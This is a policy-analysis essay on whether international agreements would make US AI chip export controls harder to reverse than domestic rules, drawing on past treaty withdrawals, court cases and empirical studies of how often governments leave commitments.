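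Congress could pass a similar statute for an AI agreement. This would make leaving legally riskier for a President, but the protection would come from American legislation, which can protect an export control too. The statute also wouldn't prevent a President from hollowing out the agreement while staying in it. The North Atlantic Treaty, for example, requires the United States to do very little, so a President could obey a court order to stay in and still leave posts empty and block joint decisions. One participant in the Brookings meeting reported that European governments worry more about this than about formal withdrawal.

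Congress can also set conditions for leaving an agreement when the United States joins it. The law under which the United States joined the WHO allows withdrawal only if the country pays its outstanding dues. Trump gave notice again in 2025, and the one-year notice period has ended, but the WHO maintains that the United States has not validly left because it has not paid. The administration has not resumed participation despite the dispute.

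### How long American exits have taken

| Agreement | Announcement or formal notice | Exit took effect | Time taken | Has the United States returned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 | Six months | No, the treaty ended |
| Paris Agreement, first exit | 1 June 2017 | 4 November 2020 | 41 months | Yes, on 19 February 2021 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 8 May 2018 | The same day | None | No |
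| INF Treaty | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 | Six months | No, the treaty ended |
| Open Skies Treaty | 22 May 2020 | 22 November 2020 | Six months | No |
| Paris Agreement, second exit | 20 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 | 12 months | No |
| UN climate convention | 7 January 2026 | Due in 2027 | At least a year | Not applicable |

The ABM Treaty had limited American and Soviet, later Russian, missile defences since 1972. President George W. Bush wanted to build a system that it prohibited, so he gave notice of withdrawal, and the thirty-year-old treaty ended six months later. BIS took about three times as long to repeal most of the Diffusion Rule after disowning it, although the treaty, unlike the rule, stayed in operation until it ended.

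A notice period does not always keep a treaty working. When the Trump administration gave notice in February 2019 that it would leave the INF Treaty, it also immediately suspended its own obligations, saying that Russia had broken the treaty. The Vienna Convention allows one party to a two-country treaty to suspend it if the other seriously breaches it.

The first US exit from the Paris Agreement took by far the longest. The agreement took effect on 4 November 2016, four days before Trump's first election. Members could not give notice for the first three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice at the earliest. The United States therefore remained a member until 11 weeks before Trump's first term ended. Some commentators suggested leaving faster by withdrawing from the parent treaty, the UN climate convention. Its three-year waiting period had ended in 1997, and a country that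 leaves it automatically leaves Paris too. The administration did not take that route.

Formal membership meant little in those years, because Trump had said in his June 2017 speech that the United States would stop carrying out the agreement that day. The waiting period also delayed only the first exit, because it ran from the date the agreement took effect. When Trump returned to office in 2025, he had to give only the year's notice. *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026) reports that he announced the second exit on inauguration day. It took effect in January 2026, with three years left in his term.

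The Iran deal was much easier to leave. Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, in a document that nobody signed. President Obama had lifted some sanctions by revoking executive orders, which a successor could reissue. Congress had imposed others by statute but allowed Presidents to waive them for 120 days to a year at a time, so the United States could keep its side of the bargain only if the President kept renewing the waivers. President Trump renewed them in January 2018 but announced in May that the United States would leave the deal. The last of the sanctions were back by early November, after companies had been given time to wind down their business with Iran.

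Trump could have left the Iran deal on his first day in office, but he stayed in it for almost 16 months. He announced the exit from the Paris Agreement, which had a much stricter withdrawal clause, less than five months after taking office. The length of the notice period does not explain how soon he decided to leave in these two cases, though a handful of cases is too few to show what makes governments leave.

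### Sixty-six exits in one memorandum

On 7 January 2026 Trump signed a single memorandum ordering the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) reproduces the memorandum, which lists 35 bodies outside the United Nations and 31 within it. The memorandum followed a review he had ordered 11 months earlier, and he wrote that he was still considering further findings.

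The number overstates how many treaties the United States left. The list ranges from the UN climate convention, which the Senate approved in 1992, to the International Cotton Advisory Committee and a forum of highway research laboratories. Some entries are offices inside the UN, such as its Department of Economic and Social Affairs, which a member state cannot leave separately. For UN entities, the memorandum therefore defines withdrawal as no longer taking part or paying, as far as the law permits. Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) notes that the practical effect is hard to measure because the administration had already disengaged from at least some of the bodies.

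The climate convention is different because it is a binding treaty with a notice period. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports that the U.S. exit is due to take effect in 2027. If it does, a President acting alone will have withdrawn the country from a treaty that two-thirds of the Senate approved.

### Getting back in

An Article II treaty needs 67 votes when all 100 senators are present, so 34 senators can block it. In practice, a President can withdraw from one alone. A more formal agreement can therefore be harder to rejoin than to leave, which people who favor treaties for their durability rarely mention.

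The Paris Agreement was easy to rejoin because President Obama had treated it as an executive agreement. President Biden sent the UN a letter on his first day in office, and 30 days later the United States was a member again. The next return may be harder because only members of the UN climate convention can join the Paris Agreement. A future President would first have to rejoin the convention, which might require a new Senate vote.

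It is unsettled whether rejoining would require a new Senate vote. Some lawyers argue that a President cannot cancel the Senate's original consent, so a successor could rely on the 1992 vote. Others in the Brookings discussion cautioned that the usual precedents concern organisations that Congress had separately authorised Presidents to join. A government that relied on the old vote might also be sued, and its partners could not be sure how the courts would rule.

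The Open Skies Treaty shows that the Senate is only part of the difficulty of rejoining a treaty. Reif and Bugos (2020), in *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal*, report that President-elect Biden had opposed the exit, which became final 19 days after his election. They also note that the military might dispose of the aircraft it used for the flights. In May 2021 the Biden administration decided against rejoining, citing Russian violations, and Russia left that December. The United States could not return to the ABM and INF treaties either, because each had depended on a bargain with Russia that no longer existed.

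The difficulty of rejoining a treaty could make a hesitant President less willing to leave. It could also encourage a President who wants to bind successors to leave, because the exit may last for decades. For AI, much depends on how often control of the White House changes. A President who supports chip controls can restore a BIS rule within days, and can rejoin an executive agreement within weeks if the other members still want one. The same President might need the votes of many senators from the other party to rejoin a treaty that an opponent had left.

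### Britain and South Africa

Courts in two other countries have required the government to go to parliament before leaving an international agreement. After the 2016 referendum on membership of the European Union (EU), British ministers planned to start the EU's two-year exit process without a vote in Parliament. They relied on the royal prerogative, which includes the power to make and leave treaties. Gina Miller challenged the plan in court, and in January 2017 the Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to three that ministers needed an act of Parliament to start the process.

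The court held that ministers needed Parliament's approval to leave the EU because leaving would change domestic law, which ministers cannot do by prerogative. A 1972 act had made EU law part of British law and given people rights that they could enforce in British courts, and leaving would remove those rights. Ministers can still withdraw from most treaties without Parliament's approval if domestic law stays the same. The judgment is therefore narrower than the rule that leaving should need as much legislative approval as joining, although participants in the Brookings meeting cited the case as the clearest example of that rule. It protects a treaty when Parliament has based domestic rights on it. In this case, that protection delayed the government only briefly. Parliament passed a short act by large majorities, and Prime Minister Theresa May gave notice on 29 March 2017, about nine weeks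 after the ruling.

South Africa's courts reached a similar result for different reasons. In October 2016 the government notified the UN that it would leave the International Criminal Court (ICC), after a dispute over South Africa's failure to arrest Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, during a 2015 visit. The Democratic Alliance, the largest opposition party, sued. In February 2017 the High Court in Pretoria ruled the notice unconstitutional and invalid. The South African constitution requires Parliament to approve treaties of this kind, and the judges reasoned that the government needed the same approval before giving notice to leave.

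The court ordered the government to revoke the notice, which it did in March, well before the one-year notice period ended. The governing African National Congress had a majority in Parliament and introduced a bill to leave later that year, but Parliament never passed it, and the party eventually gave up the idea. By the time of a 2023 summit in Johannesburg, the ICC had ordered its members to arrest Vladimir Putin. South Africa was still a member, and Putin stayed away.

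## What makes an agreement costly to abandon?

A determined government can usually meet the legal requirements for leaving an agreement, as Britain did with the EU, but it may still be held back by what it would lose at home and abroad. Some of those losses involve the laws that implement a policy, the industries that profit from it and the investments that depend on it, and these can protect an export rule just as well. The reactions of foreign partners mostly protect agreements.

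### Reputation and tied hands

A leader can make a promise more believable by making it painful to break. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, called this tying hands. Leaders commit themselves in public so that voters will punish them if they back down. Fearon contrasted this with sinking costs, for example by spending money to mobilise troops. Sunk costs can show that a leader is serious, but they don't make it harder to change course, because the money is spent whether or not the leader follows through.

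*International Institutions* (Martin, 2010) applied the same distinction to international bodies. A government that spends years negotiating and ratifying a treaty shows that it cares about the subject, but that effort does not by itself make it harder for the next government to leave.

Beth Simmons extended the argument about reputation to international law. In a 2000 study, she found that governments that had accepted a duty to the International Monetary Fund not to restrict payments for trade were less likely to impose such restrictions later. She argued that investors and other governments base their expectations on a legal promise, so a government that breaks it looks unreliable and gets worse terms in its next deal. Governments keep the promise, in her view, because they foresee this. Critics replied that the governments that accepted the duty may have been those that would have avoided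 restrictions anyway.

Elections weaken this mechanism. Voters who would punish a President for breaking a promise he made himself may reward his successor for breaking it. Tufts University's *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments* reports that 67 percent of Republicans supported leaving the Paris Agreement, 51 percent the Iran deal and 73 percent the INF Treaty, while between 74 and 84 percent of Democrats opposed each exit. President Trump therefore risked little with his own voters, especially over Paris and the INF Treaty. Announcing a withdrawal may also change opinion, and Arias's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* describes the announcement as mainly a cue for a leader's supporters.

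A domestic rule can also constrain a President who has promised voters to keep advanced chips out of China. But a foreign government has less reason to feel betrayed when Washington repeals a rule it never promised other countries it would keep.

### Losing partners' cooperation

Governments also stay in agreements because their partners' compliance depends on their own. Robert Keohane developed this argument in *After Hegemony* (1984). Reporting and monitoring let governments see who has stopped complying, and the others can then withdraw what they were giving in return. After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, Iran stayed within the deal's limits for about a year and then began to exceed them.

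This works only if partners can withhold something from the country that leaves. Members of a trade agreement can raise their tariffs against it. But Schmidt points out in *Damaged Relations* that members of an environmental treaty cannot shut a former member out of the benefits of a cleaner environment. An AI agreement could be of either type. If it gave members access to chips or to one another's safety tests, the others could cut off a country that left. If its main benefit were a lower risk of catastrophe for everyone, the other members could not take that away without harming themselves.

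American chip controls already have some of this protection without a treaty. If a new administration dropped them, the Dutch and Japanese governments would have less reason to keep their own restrictions on chipmaking machines, which cost their companies sales.

### Laws, industries and investments at home

When a legislature writes an agreement into domestic law, leaving the agreement does not remove the law. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and the next year Congress made it a crime to produce or possess chemical weapons. A President could give notice to leave the convention, but the crime would remain until Congress repealed it. Agencies also make reversal harder, because they employ trained staff and because companies organise their compliance around the agency's procedures. Statutes and agencies can protect a purely domestic rule in the same way.

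Industries that profit from an agreement defend it. In April 2017, President Trump's staff drafted a notice of withdrawal from the North American Free Trade Agreement. Farm and business groups objected, as did the leaders of Canada and Mexico, and his agriculture secretary showed him a map of the places that stood to lose, many of which had voted for him. Trump agreed to renegotiate instead of withdrawing.

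This protection depends on how much an industry gains and whether it can get the President's attention. An article in The Nation (2026) criticizing that January's mass withdrawal from international bodies notes that the list included the International Lead and Zinc Study Group and the International Cotton Advisory Committee. Both mainly supply market data that American producers use.

The best-organised industry with a stake in AI chip controls opposes them. The controls cost Nvidia sales, while any gain in national security is spread across the population. An international agreement with the same limits would not change that. An agreement that also gave chipmakers something they wanted, such as secure access to the other members' markets, would have stronger defenders at home.

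Paul Pierson's 2000 article on "increasing returns" explains how a policy can become harder to reverse with age, even if nobody especially likes it. People learn to work within the policy and make investments that would be worth less without it. Others do the same because they expect it to last, and switching to an alternative gets harder as more people adapt. Public pensions are one of Pierson's examples. Today's workers pay for today's pensioners, so if a government switched to individual savings, one generation would have to pay for both its parents' pensions and its own.

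Pierson's pension example suggests that a domestic policy can become as hard to undo as any treaty, but people have to live under it for a while first. Exporters never had to comply with the main requirements of the AI Diffusion Rule, so few companies had built a business around it when the Commerce Department dropped it.

A government can also stay in an arrangement for less rational reasons, such as what it has already spent. Good Authority's *Exiting an international organization* lists sunk costs, bureaucratic hurdles and the habit of membership among the things that delay exit, and adds that loss aversion can keep countries in losing ventures longer than makes sense. These effects probably matter most when a government is only mildly unhappy with the arrangement.

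Increasing returns can also work in reverse. If an organisation is worth joining because others belong to it, each departure makes it less valuable to the remaining members. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight other countries had followed by the end of 2017. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, treat these departures as a possible domino effect, but note that countries leaving the same body may simply share a complaint about it. They find that most exits do not trigger others.

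### Ties to alliances and trade

G. John Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2001) that the United States built a lasting order after 1945 partly by binding itself and its allies into shared institutions. Security guarantees, trade and regular consultation supported one another, so a government that broke one arrangement put others at risk. South Korea faced this kind of pressure in the mid-1970s, when it planned to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium for nuclear weapons. It cancelled the purchase after American officials warned that going ahead would endanger the alliance.

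The pressure worked because South Korea depended on the United States for its defence, and the United States did not depend on South Korea in the same way. Tying an AI agreement to American security guarantees would therefore bind Japan or the Netherlands more firmly than the United States, but people who want American chip controls to last worry mainly about American elections.

Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, doubts that governments bind themselves even in alliances. He argues that leaders keep their commitments flexible because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. If he is right, governments might also avoid AI agreements that would be hard to leave, at least while they are unsure what the technology will do. A purely domestic rule has no link to an alliance, although allies can ask a government to keep one as part of a wider bargain.

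### When would a new government leave?

A simple decision rule combines these costs with the notice periods in withdrawal clauses. Suppose a government gains *g* for each year it is free of a commitment, has *T* years left in office, must wait *n* years after giving notice and faces an exit cost of *C*. It leaves if

*g* × (*T* − *n*) > *C*

Suppose a new government has four years in office and would gain 10 a year from dropping an export rule. The numbers are invented, and the units could be votes, money or anything else a government cares about. The rule has no notice period, so the government would gain 40 in total. If few people would object, its losses from repeal might be 5, and it repeals the rule. Now suppose the same limits are in an agreement with a year's notice and partners who would retaliate, so that leaving would bring losses of 50. The government would have only three years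 outside the agreement and gain 30, so it stays.

| Case | Yearly gain | Years left in office | Years of notice | Total gain | Exit cost | Government's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export rule with few defenders | 10 | 4 | 0 | 40 | 5 | Repeals it |
| Agreement with partners who would retaliate | 10 | 4 | 1 | 30 | 50 | Stays |
| Agreement with indifferent partners | 10 | 4 | 1 | 30 | 20 | Leaves |
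| Agreement with partners who would retaliate, under a more hostile government | 20 | 4 | 1 | 60 | 50 | Leaves |
| Agreement with partners who would retaliate, under a government sure of a second term | 10 | 8 | 1 | 70 | 50 | Leaves |
| Export rule that industries have built around | 10 | 4 | 0 | 40 | 45 | Keeps it |
| Export rule that the new government mostly likes | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 5 | Keeps it |

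The agreement ends if its partners are indifferent or the government dislikes it enough. The export rule survives if industries depend on it or the new government has little reason to repeal it. The last row resembles the Trump administration's decision to keep the January 2025 foundry rule.

The notice period does not change the government's decision in this example. Even without it, the government would gain only 40 from leaving the agreement with partners who would retaliate, which is less than the exit cost of 50. A year's notice would change the decision only if the exit cost were at least 30 but below 40. Notice matters more late in a term, because a government with a year left in office gains nothing by giving a year's notice unless it expects to win re-election or wants to bind its successor.

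A notice period also fails to delay the gain from abandoning an agreement if a government stops complying at once, as the first Trump administration said it would with the Paris Agreement. For a government willing to do that, *n* is close to zero, however long a notice period the withdrawal clause requires.

Sometimes a government gains so much by leaving an agreement that no realistic consequence would deter it. Burundi left the International Criminal Court in 2017 after the court began looking into human rights abuses there. In Khan's (2025) interview, *Dr. Felicity Vabulas on her book "Exit from International Organizations"*, Vabulas says that governments that leave the court are often trying to escape accountability. A government that thought an AI agreement was depriving it of a decisive military lead might make a similar calculation.

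Another weakness of the rule is that a government may give notice without wanting to leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that withdrawal is often a last attempt to renegotiate. In 2018 President Trump threatened to take the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates mail between countries. He won lower costs for the United States and withdrew the threat before the waiting period ended. A notice period makes this tactic easier, because a government can announce its exit, win concessions and stay.

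Even clauses meant to discourage countries from leaving a treaty can become bargaining tools. Many investment treaties have a clause that protects existing investors for years after a country ends the treaty, which should discourage exit by delaying its benefits. Wu (2024) examined 473 such treaties across 112 countries. Countries that ranked higher on performance indicators were more likely to end a treaty unilaterally when this clause posed a longer-term threat to investment relations. Wu suggests that countries whose reputations have improved can use this kind of exit as leverage.

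### What leaving has cost

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas have assembled records of withdrawals from formal international organisations since 1914. In their book *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), they test what happens to countries after they leave. Its chapter "The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States" links withdrawal to worse political risk ratings and lower investor confidence. Other countries became less likely to sign treaties with the country that left, and that country became less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. The reputational damage varied with the standing of the country and the organisation before the exit.

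The researchers found much smaller material losses. Countries that withdrew from economic organisations, which make up more than half of the total, suffered limited economic harm on average. The researchers had expected this, because governments tend to withdraw when they can bear the losses, and they can often replace what they lose.

These penalties would affect some countries more than others in AI policy. The United States and China have permanent seats on the Security Council, so neither risks losing an election for one. The link with investor confidence is also hard to interpret, because political turmoil can both frighten investors and lead a government to leave an organisation.

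Schmidt's study is better at separating the effect of an exit from its causes. He collected the ratifications and withdrawals the UN recorded for 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010, and identified 222 cases in which a country was the first to leave a treaty while others remained bound by it. For each exit, he counted how many of the departing country's existing treaties other countries joined each year. He compared these counts for members of the treaty it left and similar countries outside that treaty, before and after the country announced it was leaving.

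In the seven years after a country left a treaty, the remaining members joined 7.9 percent fewer treaties with it than the comparison suggests they otherwise would have. Schmidt calculates that for a typical treaty with 25 members, this means 339 ratifications instead of 368, or a little over one fewer per member. That is a real penalty, but perhaps not enough to deter a President from leaving.

Schmidt tested whether the gap opened before the exits by pretending that each had happened two years earlier, and found no significant drop. This makes it less likely that relations were already deteriorating. Countries outside the treaty did not change their behaviour, although they should have become more cautious if leaving a treaty gave a country a general reputation for unreliability. Schmidt concludes that leaving mainly damages relations with the countries that remain in the treaty.

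The diplomatic penalty was larger when a major power left and when the treaty had at least 20 members. In a separate test, the effect was not statistically significant for treaties with fewer than 19 members. An AI agreement among the few countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines would be much smaller than that. Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, and the data exclude political commitments. The evidence for a penalty is therefore weakest for the kinds of AI agreement that governments seem most likely to make.

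### France's break with NATO arrangements in 1966

Schmidt examined in detail the case of France, whose president, Charles de Gaulle, announced in March 1966 that it would withdraw from the NATO agreement on the status of allied forces. The alliance had to move its headquarters from Paris to Brussels, and the American defence secretary estimated that getting US forces out of France would cost between $175 million and $275 million. De Gaulle had said as early as 1958 that he would leave NATO if he governed France, and the allies had begun preparing in 1965.

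President Johnson ordered American officials to be polite and avoid reprisals, but many were furious. When de Gaulle said that American troops must leave, Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked whether that included the dead in military cemeteries. Senior US officials urged West Germany to let French troops stay on German soil only on terms they expected France to reject. Countries outside NATO reacted differently. Schmidt found no statement on the crisis by a Japanese official in the *Japan Times* for March and April, while the Soviet ambassador in Paris said Moscow would gladly sign an alliance or a non-aggression pact.

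From 1966, NATO members joined fewer multilateral treaties with France, relative to countries outside the alliance. The drop lasted until about 1970, when de Gaulle died, and had disappeared by 1972. Many officials had believed they could wait for him to go and that France would then return to negotiations.

### Does the penalty follow the country or the leader?

France's recovery supports a common objection to the reputation argument, that other governments blame the leader who broke the promise and forgive the country when that leader goes. Reactions to the American exit from the Iran deal fit this view. The Australian prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, regretted the decision but noted that Trump had long promised it. Turnbull had learned something about Trump from the exit, but perhaps little about how a different president would behave.

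Schmidt tested this objection on his full set of exits by comparing countries that changed leaders within six years with those that did not. The penalty was about the same in both groups, so France may be unusual. But a new leader does not always reject the old policy, and the test does not show how partners treat a country whose new government apologises and tries to rejoin, as the Biden administration did with the Paris Agreement.

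Other sceptics think that a country's reputation is specific to each issue. George Downs and Michael Jones argued that a country can be unreliable on the environment and still be trusted on trade. Schmidt's results only partly support this view. When a country left an economic or security treaty, its partners also became less willing to join it in human rights and environmental treaties. Leaving a human rights or environmental treaty had a weaker effect on economic and security cooperation, and some of that decline may have begun before the exit. A government that left an AI agreement would probably lose cooperation in more areas if its partners saw it as a security or trade agreement.

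If the penalty does follow the country, it may deter leaders less than its size suggests, because they will be out of office for part of it. For the agreement with an exit cost of 50, suppose the cost falls evenly over seven years from the announcement. A government with four years left would bear about 29 of it, just below the 30 it gains from three years outside the agreement. If it cared only about its own term, it would now leave.

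## How often do governments leave, and does a change of government matter?

In a typical year, a government has roughly a one-in-2,000 chance of leaving any given international organisation it belongs to. Studies of alliances and trade find that a new leader makes less difference in democracies than recent American politics suggests. But governments tend to join agreements they expect to keep easily, so these findings are a poor guide to how long a demanding agreement would last.

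### Counting withdrawals

In the first large count of treaty withdrawals, *Exiting Treaties*, the legal scholar Laurence Helfer (2005) found that between 1945 and 2004 countries ratified multilateral treaties registered with the UN 32,021 times and left them 1,547 times. From 1975, a country left a treaty about once every ten days, though lawyers had generally thought of withdrawal as extraordinary. Ratifications were also growing, and withdrawals held steady or fell slightly relative to them. Countries had left only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5 percent.

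Many of these exits broke no promise in any ordinary sense. Foreign ministries sometimes withdraw from treaties that no longer matter, and a country that ratifies a new version of a labour convention may automatically leave the old one. Schmidt, whose data exclude exits that countries coordinated, found 572 exits against 74,255 ratifications between 1945 and 2010. That is 0.8 percent of ratifications, compared with 4.8 percent in Helfer's data, and different definitions of an exit probably explain much of the gap.

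Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied withdrawals from international organisations, a narrower category than treaties. They included only treaty-based bodies with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. They found 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, with no upward trend. Withdrawals peaked in periods of upheaval, such as 1935 to 1940, when the Axis powers and others left the League of Nations, and 1949 to 1952, when the Soviet Union and its allies left bodies including the WHO.

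The one-in-2,000 figure comes from the same researchers' 2019 study, which recorded about 200 withdrawals from 493 organisations since 1945. Their largest analysis had about 420,000 observations, each covering one country's membership of one organisation for one year, according to *Exit from intergovernmental organizations* (Weyrauch, 2021).

Governments threaten to leave much more often than they leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas give one estimate that governments follow through on only about 10 percent of these threats. About half of the countries that leave eventually return. The Netherlands left the International Whaling Commission in 1959, returned in 1962, left again in 1970 and returned in 1977.

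Governments are more likely to leave an international organisation when their preferences have moved away from those of the other members. Declining power also makes leaving more likely, because these governments expect to have less bargaining power later. The researchers found no consistent link between withdrawal and nationalism or populism. Although President Trump has withdrawn from international organisations, many nationalist governments stay in the ones they criticise.

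### Organisations that survive without working

A commitment can also end because the organisation behind it stops operating. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) tracks 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014. About a quarter of them (136) ceased to operate, meaning that they fell below three members, held no full meeting for ten years or closed their secretariat. Earlier research had put the share at more than a third. The new figure is lower partly because it excludes organisations that were replaced by another, as the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced its predecessor in 1995.

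Withdrawals were seldom to blame, since only 7 percent of the deaths came after any member had withdrawn. The researchers used a survival model to estimate how withdrawals changed an organisation's risk of death in the following year, after allowing for factors such as its purpose and size. Withdrawals in general did not significantly raise the risk, but the exit of a founding member multiplied it by about five.

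The exit of an economically powerful member appeared to cut an organisation's risk of dying almost to zero. An estimate that extreme probably means that no organisation in the sample happened to die in the year after such an exit, so it is weak evidence that losing a powerful member does any good. The researchers suggest that the risk falls because such exits prompt reforms, unite the remaining members or end with the powerful country's return.

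An organisation can also survive for decades without doing much. Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) examined international economic organisations since 1950 and found that about 52 percent were functioning, 10 percent were essentially dead and 38 percent were "zombies", which still existed but had stopped delivering much to their members. Organisations whose secretariats could attract talented staff and set policy independently were more likely to stay active.

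In a later paper, *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, Gray (2026) cautions against treating every stagnant organisation as a failure. A body that keeps meeting preserves its legal authority and its members' habit of coordinating, so it can revive when politics change. An AI agreement might not have time to revive, because while it was dormant, companies could build the systems it was meant to limit.

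### Does a new government break its predecessor's promises?

The strongest direct evidence on changes of government comes from military alliances. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied two-country alliances between 1919 and 2001. They tested whether a country was more likely to break off an alliance before its scheduled end when a new leader drew support from different groups in society than the previous leader had. Early breaks were more likely after such changes in non-democracies, but the changes had no effect in democracies.

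McGillivray and Smith (2004), in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States*, found a similar pattern in trade, which stayed fairly constant when a democracy changed leaders but not when an autocracy did. One likely reason is that democratic leaders need such broad support that much of one leader's coalition also matters to the next.

Democracy itself may not be the cause, however. In *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously*, Gibler and Nieman found that democracies were no more reliable as allies than other countries once their model also accounted for how states develop. Their result concerns reliability in general, so it does not overturn the finding about new leaders, but it makes democratic institutions a less certain explanation for that finding.

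Alliances before 2001 are also weak evidence about the commitments that divide American parties today. Many American alliances have had supporters in both parties, so a new President had less reason to end them. By contrast, the United States left UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, under Trump in 2018, returned under Biden in 2023 and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026. The finding for democracies may therefore hold on average but fail for an agreement that one party campaigns against.

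Disagreement within a government can matter too. Weyrauch examined democracies between 1965 and 2014 and found that coalition governments left organisations about as often as single-party governments. The likelihood of exit seemed to depend on how far the parties holding the main foreign and economic ministries disagreed about international cooperation. When the country was at odds with an organisation's other members, this disagreement made exit less likely, presumably because one party could block it. It made exit more likely when there was no such conflict, perhaps because one party could push through a withdrawal that attracted little attention.

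Those results are tentative, since the paper is a draft and exits are rare. They are also more relevant to the Netherlands, a partner in the chip controls, than to the United States, because the Netherlands is usually governed by coalitions.

New leaders may have their largest effect before a country joins an agreement. Bohmelt (2019), in *International Treaty Ratification and Leader Turnover*, argues that a leader who relies on different social groups than the previous leader did is less likely to ratify a treaty that the previous leader supported. In January 2017, Trump abandoned the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that the Obama administration had signed but Congress had never approved. A count of withdrawals would miss this reversal because the United States had not joined.

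### How long domestic measures last

Presidents can revoke an executive order with a signature, but most orders survive. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Thrower (2017) studied how long orders last and what leads later Presidents to change them. An extension of Thrower's data covers nearly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and January 2021, and about three-quarters of them have never been revoked. Excluding ceremonial orders, the chance of revocation in the next presidential term was about 11 percent. It was roughly 4.5 percentage points higher if the next President came from the other party.

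Some revocations only clear away obsolete orders. In 1986 President Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, nearly a quarter of all the revocations in Thrower's original data, and most had long since served their purpose. By contrast, every president since 1993 who took over from the other party has reversed his predecessor's position on the "Mexico City policy", which bars foreign organisations that provide abortions from receiving American aid.

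An order is also harder to undo if it has already had practical effects. Presidents revoked 21 percent of the orders that released, moved or set aside government property or staff, compared with 30 percent of other orders. A ban on chip exports is more like those other orders, because officials have to keep enforcing it. Permission to export can't be fully undone, because a new President could ban sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China again but could not recover the chips that had already arrived.

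Later Congresses can also change or repeal statutes. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell traced every federal domestic programme created between 1971 and 2003 and found that Congress often restructured or ended them. It was most likely to do so when its party make-up differed substantially from that of the Congress that created the programme. Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan, who studied major laws, argued that later Congresses are more likely to amend those that were complex or divisive when they passed, and an export control statute could easily be both.

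In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko used similar methods to compare the two main kinds of binding American agreement, with a sample of 7,966 agreements concluded between 1982 and 2012. Nyarko found that treaties approved by the Senate last longer than executive agreements, and suggests that this is because Senate approval takes more political effort from a President. Both kinds of agreement involve foreign partners, so on this account a domestic vote explains the difference.

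Koremenos (2019) points out that "durability" in Nyarko's study means that an agreement stays in *Treaties in Force*, the government's published list. An agreement can disappear from that list because it has served its purpose. If executive agreements more often cover short projects, they will stay on the list for less time even if no President breaks one. Presidents may also send the Senate mainly agreements they already expect to last.

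### Why the rates are hard to compare

| Commitment | What counts as an end | How often it happens |
|---|---|---|
| One country's membership of an international organisation | The country withdraws | About 0.05 percent a year |
| Multilateral treaty concluded since 1945 | At least one country leaves | 3.5 percent of treaties by 2004 |
| International organisation | It stops operating | About 25 percent of organisations by 2014 |
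| Alliance commitment in wartime | The ally does not act as promised | About 25 percent of the time |
| US executive order | A President revokes it | About 11 percent in the next presidential term |

Over a four-year term, a country has about a 0.2 percent chance of leaving an organisation. It would be badly misleading to compare this with the 11 percent for executive orders and conclude that international memberships are more than fifty times as durable.

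The figures describe different populations. The 0.2 percent is an average across many countries and hundreds of organisations, most of which give their members little reason to leave. The 11 percent comes from one country, where Presidents use orders partly to pursue their own party's goals. A President who wants to change an order may also revoke it and issue a new one, whereas governments can amend a treaty without leaving it.

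The organisation figures also omit most of the American exits that people argue about. The Paris Agreement and the Iran nuclear deal are not organisations, so leaving them does not count. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, Trump's January 2026 list of 66 bodies included only a handful of them.

Counts of exits and revocations also leave out cases where a government breaches or weakens a commitment without formally ending it. The United States, for example, has withheld UN dues and blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body while remaining a member of both organisations.

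Wartime alliances give some idea of how much such counts can miss. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, Leeds (2003) found that countries kept their alliance commitments about 75 percent of the time. Alliances are most burdensome to their members in wartime, so this figure is probably a better guide to a demanding AI agreement than the rate at which countries leave organisations in ordinary years.

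### The selection problem

Even an accurate count of broken commitments would not show whether the agreements had changed anyone's behaviour. Suppose 100 governments consider a treaty that bans exports of a certain chip. Eighty have no companies that make the chip, and they sign. The other 20 profit from selling it and refuse. Every member complies and none leaves, but the treaty has not stopped any shipments. This is a selection effect, in which governments join agreements whose terms they would have followed anyway, so the agreements look more binding than they are.

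Scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes had observed that countries generally comply with treaties even when enforcement is weak. The Chayeses attributed most lapses to unclear rules or a lack of capacity. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom responded in a 1996 article, accepting that compliance was high but arguing that this was usually because treaties required little.

The depth of an agreement is how far it makes governments depart from what they would otherwise have done. In a deep agreement, each government has more to gain by cheating while the others comply, so the agreement needs stronger punishments to deter cheating. Compliance with shallow agreements therefore gives little reason to expect compliance with deep ones.

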